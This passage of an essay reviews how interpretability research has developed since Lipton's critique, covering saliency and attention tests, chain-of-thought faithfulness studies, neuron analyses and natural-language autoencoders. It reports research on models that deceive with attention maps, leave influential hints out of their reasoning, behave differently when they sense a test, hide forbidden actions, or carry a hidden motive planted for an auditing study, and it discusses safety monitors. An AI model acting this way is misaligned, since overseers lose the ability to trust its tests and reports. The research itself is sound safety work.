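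Some failures, however, matter for almost any purpose. The lecture cites a test by Adebayo and colleagues (2018), who replaced a network's trained weights with random ones and redrew its saliency maps. This destroys what the network has learned, but some maps still looked plausible. Such a map can't be good evidence of what the network learned, and may show little more than outlines already in the picture. Lipton and Chai conclude that we can learn nothing about the model from most current saliency maps without further information. The test doesn't support a conclusion that broad, because it can identify maps that ignore the weights but doesn't show that maps that change with the weights are useless.

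The lecture also describes *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019), by Pruthi and colleagues, including Lipton. Many language networks compute attention weights, which set how much each word contributes to a weighted average inside the network. People often take a high weight as a sign that the model relies on that word. Pruthi and colleagues trained a model to give little attention to words it was not supposed to use, and this worked even when the model provably still relied on them. A company could therefore show a regulator an attention map that gives the forbidden words little weight, even though its model uses them. This is the kind of plausible but misleading explanation that Lipton had warned about. Defenders of attention weights still have to explain why the original weights deserve more trust, although the result does not prove that weights mislead when nobody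 has tampered with them.

By 2023 Lipton had also become more critical of the word "interpretability". One slide contains only the phrase "Waste-basket taxon", a biological term for a group that holds whatever fits nowhere else. On another, he writes that interpretability is not a condiment. To interpret a model, people must commit to what it is a model of, which variables matter and how they are related. The flu example showed how much the meaning of a weight depends on these choices.

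*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) extends the randomization test to newer methods. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found brain activity that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures, because it made many comparisons without correcting for chance. The paper collects similar results for neural networks with random weights. Researchers have found apparently meaningful explanations of these networks using sparse autoencoders, which split a network's activity into many features that are each seldom active. They have also found them using methods that search for the parts of a network responsible for a behaviour.

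The remedy it proposes is to run the same analysis on many randomized copies of the network. The p-value is then

(1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random copies)

With 20 copies, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so even so few copies can be enough to fall below the usual 0.05 threshold.

The paper tries this on probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a concept from a network's internal activity. Probes on every layer of BERT could tell positive film reviews from negative ones much better than chance. But probes on 100 randomized copies also did well, and no layer of the trained network did significantly better. For parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better than the randomized copies. Much of the information is already in the words, and random layers preserve it. But in a small language model,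 the final layers did represent the locations of places better than the randomized versions did.

Passing this test doesn't mean that an explanation is the only one that fits. Suppose a network copies its input to two parts, A and B, and turns its output on if either part is on. With B switched off, A alone reproduces the behaviour perfectly, and B does the same with A switched off. "A does it" and "B does it" are then equally simple and equally accurate. Researchers can show that A is not the full explanation by forcing it off while B keeps working, because the output does not change. In a large network with many backup routes, they may not know in advance which experiments they need. Lipton asks for evidence that an explanation meets its objective, but if the objective is to find the mechanism, researchers must also rule out rival explanations that fit equally well.

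### When language models explain themselves

The text explanations in Lipton's essay came from a second model trained to imitate people. Language models now produce their own explanations, and many write out their reasoning before they answer. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested whether this reasoning is faithful by adding hints to 498 multiple-choice questions, such as a sign that the user favours one answer. If a hint changes a model's answer but does not appear in the reasoning, the reasoning has left out something that affected the answer.

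Across 12 models with downloadable weights, the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 40% to 90% of such cases. A model's family and training method predicted this rate better than its size did. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young takes this as a sign that models suppress what they have recognized, although a short answer would leave out much of the reasoning anyway. The standard of correctness is still a problem here, because different automatic methods of judging the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

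A model's written reasoning may also give readers a poor idea of which steps mattered. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) restarted small language models 50 times from each step of their solutions to maths problems, to measure how much each step changed the chance of reaching the same final answer. In one geometry problem, a step that suggested checking the setup for an error made no difference, while a similar-looking step about one point's coordinates raised the chance from about 52% to 94%. When other language models read the solutions, the more capable ones could partly identify the important steps but fell well short of what was achievable.

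An explanation that leaves things out might still help people predict what the model will do. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked 18 models for yes-or-no judgements, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and for explanations. Other language models then predicted the first model's answer for a slightly different patient, with and without its explanation. The score is the share of errors that the explanation removes:

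(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, for example, the score is 9/30, or 30%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%.

Mayne and colleagues then replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. Scores fell only a little, for example from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family. The unrelated model's explanation therefore provided roughly nine-tenths of the benefit. The remainder is evidence of some self-knowledge in models, but this effect is much smaller than the headline scores.

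Some explanations were badly misleading. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car run into four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men. In 5–15% of cases, depending on the model, the explanation led every predictor to the wrong answer.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that faithfulness tests should not treat a single run as definitive, because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. Mayne and colleagues checked how much this randomness affected the scores of two models. It explained about a third of one model's shortfall from a perfect score and about a seventh of the other's, so most of the shortfall had other causes.

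The predictors in that study were language models, and people may benefit less. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, had 28 people predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions after seeing its answer to a related one. With GPT-4's explanations, their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%. Hong and Roth call the improvement consistent, but accuracy did not change on one of the seven question types and fell slightly on another. A language model given the same task agreed with people's predictions only about 60% of the time, which is a reason to be cautious about substituting models for people in these tests.

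The explanations raised people's confidence much more than their accuracy. Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, while participants made two more correct predictions per hundred. Some participants abandoned a correct prediction because of a persuasive detail that had no bearing on the model's next answer. If Hong and Roth had asked only about confidence, the explanations would have looked very successful.

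## The three questions put to alignment research

Lipton wrote about doctors, lenders and courts, but his vocabulary also spread to AI alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as people intend. An overview on the Alignment Forum, a website for such research, turned his categories into questions about a model, such as whether a person can work through its steps and whether its training comes with any guarantees. The overview's reasons for wanting interpretability include contestability, which Lipton had mostly cut from the magazine version of his paper.

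The overview also changed what the categories mean. It treats transparency as something people can know before training begins, and post-hoc interpretability as whatever they learn from the model afterwards. Madsen and colleagues (2024) likewise sort methods by whether a model is understandable by design or explained after training. Lipton had sorted them by what people learn, which may be how the model works or some other useful information. The two ways of sorting cut across each other:

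| | Shows how the model works | Gives other useful information |
|---|---|---|
| By design | A short list of rules | A model trained to give a reason with each answer |
| After training | A tested account of what a neuron does | Similar past cases for a doctor to compare |

Mechanistic interpretability belongs at the lower left. Researchers study a network after it has been trained, so their work is post-hoc in the newer sense, but they want to know how the network operates, which Lipton calls transparency. A reader who takes "post-hoc" in Lipton's sense could wrongly conclude that these researchers are not trying to describe the model's workings.

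This combination also shows that Lipton's advice is incomplete, because it requires evidence only for post-hoc explanations. Researchers have to infer what a neuron in a large network does because they can't show it directly, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses random networks to illustrate how easily they can be wrong. Claims about mechanisms therefore need the same kind of evidence as post-hoc explanations.

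### A fixed meaning for "mechanistic"

Lipton asked everyone who claims interpretability to define it, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) do so for one branch of the field in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They define mechanistic interpretability as the practice of producing explanations that are model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable. That is, the explanations concern the network itself, refer to things that really exist inside it, trace how causes lead step by step to the output, and could be shown to be wrong by an experiment.

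They also want more from an explanation than the right outputs. Suppose one program adds up the whole numbers from 1 to 100 one at a time, and another calculates 100 × 101 / 2. Both give 5,050, but a description of the second program would misdescribe the first. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation faithful to the extent that the intermediate values it gives at each layer match the network's on a stated set of inputs. By this standard, the simple stand-in models that Rudin objected to could be bad explanations even if their outputs matched the black box's in every case.

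The definition identifies the property researchers are claiming and gives some idea of how to test for it, but it doesn't specify what the explanation is for. Ayonrinde and Jaburi are interested in networks as scientific objects and treat applications such as medical diagnosis as secondary. They point out that people know every weight and calculation in a network and can change any of them, yet do not understand how it handles new inputs. Erasmus and colleagues would count the full list of calculations as an explanation, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi want something shorter that captures the regularities, as an equation for a pendulum can replace a long table of its positions.

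Such a description may not exist in a form that people can understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that it does, at least for the algorithms that let networks generalise, and accept that mechanistic interpretability cannot succeed if they are wrong. They also allow that a network may have memorised some answers or may rely on a collection of faulty rules of thumb. In those cases a faithful explanation could be long and untidy, so a neat one would be reason to suspect that it was unfaithful.

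### Starting from the goal at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team has moved towards the question this definition leaves open. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes the team's shift over the previous year away from ambitious reverse-engineering of networks. The team now picks problems it thinks matter for the safe arrival of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people), prefers those that suit its skills, and measures progress by experiment.

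*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* takes its motivating example from Anthropic. Researchers call it evaluation awareness when a model treats a situation as a test. If a model behaves well in a safety test for that reason, the result is a poor guide to how it will behave elsewhere. Anthropic's team tried to reduce evaluation awareness in its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 by steering, which means adding a chosen list of numbers to the model's internal activity while it runs. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, reports that this simple method worked better than more complex ones.

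The researchers have a clear goal here, which is to find out how the model acts when it does not treat the situation as a test. The property they need is modest, because they only have to find one direction in the model's activity that affects evaluation awareness and can leave the rest of the network unexplained. The evidence is a change in behaviour, although steering might also change behaviour by disrupting the model in some general way. A comparison with random directions of the same strength would help to distinguish general disruption from an effect on evaluation awareness.

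Nanda wants researchers to test their methods on proxy tasks, meaning measurable tasks connected to a safety goal. This meets Lipton's demand for a stated objective better than most of the papers he criticised did. But a proxy score, like test accuracy, can leave out something people care about. Doshi-Velez and Kim require experimental evidence before they accept a proxy, and nobody can yet run that kind of experiment for a future risk, so the connection between the proxy and the real goal depends partly on argument.

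### Does each neuron have one job?

Another group of researchers is reviving the hope that language models are decomposable, which for Lipton means that each part has an intuitive meaning. A language model keeps a long list of numbers for each token (a word or part of a word), and its layers update the list in turn. A neuron uses the list to calculate a single number, called its activation, then multiplies a fixed set of numbers by it and adds the result back to the list. Researchers had largely given up on neurons as units of explanation because many respond to unrelated things. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The leading theory was that networks have too few neurons to give each concept its own, so unrelated concepts share neurons, and researchers trained sparse autoencoders to separate them.

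In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread the evidence. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and had helped to find one of the standard examples of folding. Counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, about 90% of neurons have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure, though the tools and the models have both changed since then.

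Cammarata says the 90% figure depends on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations one includes, and treats it as a rough indication. For example, Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then grew during training to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who knows this history sees one job that branched out, but someone who sees only the texts that activate the neuron might count two. Lipton's definition has the same weakness, because it doesn't specify when a meaning is intuitive enough.

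Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, avoid part of this difficulty by examining what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama 3.1 pushes the model towards the name "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for the writer of the fourth Gospel. The neuron responds to two unrelated subjects but has the same effect on the output in both cases. Shone and Dunlap find that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This finding is narrower than a claim that each neuron has a single function, because a neuron could contribute different concepts on different occasions.

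Goodfire's *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tests how well short descriptions written by AI agents capture what each neuron does. From the description alone, a second model could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire on a passage. The task was fairly easy, though, because the comparison was with random text. A description such as "Colorado" separates passages about Colorado from random ones even if the neuron responds just as strongly to Utah.

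A harder test was to switch a neuron off and replace it with activations simulated from its description. Where the neuron fires strongly, this repaired 73% of the damage that the best possible replacement could have repaired. The agents could also write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. These results are better evidence because a vague description would not help much with either task.

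Even if every neuron had a clear meaning, nobody could simulate the model. Tigges and colleagues found that one model could do without the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations they tested at each step, with only a 2.9% rise in its prediction error. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) then applied the same limit to 23 open models. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons required falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number required for each token rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000 because the largest model has so many more neurons. At ten seconds per neuron, a person would need more than a month of nonstop work to follow one token in the largest model.

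The 90% estimate concerns what neurons mean, so these counts don't refute it, and inneratom-ai has yet to test it. The counts do show why Lipton separated decomposability from simulatability. A readable part can help an investigator who knows where to look, even when the whole model is too big to follow. But readable neurons don't make every fact easy to locate. Shone and Dunlap report that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represent related concepts.

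### Turning activity into text

Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim for a full account of how networks work. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that the team now gives more weight to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team needs to explain incidents in which models misbehaved, including cyberattacks on real systems and attempts to hide forbidden actions. It also worries that models are doing more of their thinking without writing it down, so people who read only their outputs and written reasoning will miss problems.

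One response is to translate a model's internal activity into text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use two further copies of the model for this. The first receives a list of numbers from inside the original model and writes a description. The second sees only the description and tries to recreate the numbers. Training rewards the pair for making this error small:

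error = average of (original numbers − recreated numbers)², summed over the list

The researchers measure success by the share of the numbers' variation that the second copy recovers. It starts at about 0.3–0.4, after both copies have practised on ordinary summaries of text, and ends at 0.6–0.8.

In Lipton's terms, these descriptions are post-hoc text explanations. The game-playing system in his essay could succeed just by sounding right, but here a description earns a reward only if it carries information about the model's activity. Individual sentences can still be false. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that nothing in the objective requires the text to be readable or even related in meaning to the activity. They keep it readable with initial training on summaries and a penalty for drifting too far.

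The resulting descriptions often get the theme right but the details wrong. For example, if a text mentions a historical dynasty, the description may name a king the text doesn't mention. People can catch this error by checking the text, but they have no such check when a description makes a false claim about the model's reasoning.

To test whether the descriptions are connected to the model's behaviour, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 complete a rhyme. The description at the end of the first line suggested that the model was planning to rhyme with "rabbit". They changed the rabbit words in the description to mouse words, converted both versions back into numbers, and added the difference to the model's activity. When they added it strongly enough, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, but the intervention worked only about half the time. This is evidence of a causal connection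 in one toy case. The failures might mean that the description was wrong, or that the plan was also present at other layers and tokens.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs of evaluation awareness in the descriptions for 26% of problems in a well-known coding test, compared with less than 1% of real conversations. Nobody knows the true rates, so the best available check is indirect. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the signs became rarer when they rewrote test scenarios to be more realistic, which fits their interpretation but can't confirm the exact percentages.

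Auditing can be tested on a problem with a known answer. Anthropic trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to have a hidden motive behind dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe, and asked an AI auditor to find it. The auditor succeeded in 12–15% of attempts with the descriptions and in less than 3% without them, even when it had other interpretability tools. This test is close to what Lipton wanted because it states an objective and measures an improvement. However, the success rate is low, the problem is artificial, and Anthropic interprets the result cautiously.

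How much a user must trust the descriptions depends on the task. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker, which led the researchers to training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer. The researchers could check the data themselves, so a wrong description would have wasted only some of their time.

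A monitor that must catch dangerous actions as they happen has to be much more reliable, because nobody may have time to check each alarm and a missed action could do harm. In May 2026, Anthropic considered the method too expensive for large-scale monitoring. By December, according to Lindsey, tools that turn activity into text were becoming the basis of monitors in regular use at the company, but were not yet reliable enough to be the main defence.

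### Research before its use is known

Lipton's advice to name an objective first could discourage useful exploration. Shone and Dunlap's work on neurons is a fair test of this objection. Their first paper examines only whether neurons are readable. The companion paper, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), uses neurons to detect harmful text. Neurons chosen for their meaning generally did this better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Krishnan would say that a developer who has the labels should train a classifier instead of using the neurons.

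Shone and Dunlap examined models that developers had trained to "unlearn" hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. A test of the model's answers could easily have missed this, since a model may fail the test whether the knowledge is hidden or gone.

So exploration can be worthwhile before anyone knows its use, and Lindsey's team still does basic science alongside its safety work. This fits Lipton's advice if the advice applies only to what researchers claim. They can study neurons without promising a benefit, but once they say their findings make a model safer or easier to control, they need to state an objective and give evidence that the findings serve it.

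For many safety goals, that evidence has to be causal. A neuron that fires on harmful text may be good enough for a filter if future text resembles the test examples. But changing the model's behaviour, or predicting it in new conditions, requires knowing what causes it. A correlation may break when conditions change, as the link between asthma and low risk would have broken if hospitals had sent asthmatics home. Switching a neuron off or editing a description can separate causes from correlates.

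But interventions alone are not enough, because causal analyses can also mislead. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that teams of neuroscientists reached different results from the same brain data and the same question. The paper argues that researchers should treat an explanation as an estimate, report how uncertain it is, and test it against specific alternatives.

### Where the essay has aged

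Lipton limited the essay to supervised learning. Language models first learn to predict text, but developers then train them further with rewards, and many now act over long sequences of steps. There is often no list of correct answers for how an agent should behave. Lipton's diagnosis is more relevant here because the reward can leave out even more of what people want than a test score does.

It also weakens an assumption behind held-out tests. Lipton knew that conditions change after testing and that people adapt to a model, as credit applicants do. But a diabetes model does not treat patients differently because they are part of a test, whereas a language model may behave differently because it is being tested. A larger test of the same kind would not solve this problem. Interpretability then has the purpose of checking whether the test was valid, which none of the five desiderata quite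 describes.

The 2018 version also stated that the predictive models of the day could not reason. That was reasonable for a program that scores loan applications, but it no longer holds for AI in general. Language models solve difficult problems in many steps, and Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at doing so without writing the steps down. OpenAI has reported that people can learn less from the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra than from that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. When such a model does something harmful, investigators want to know the reasoning that led to it, which the written record may not contain.
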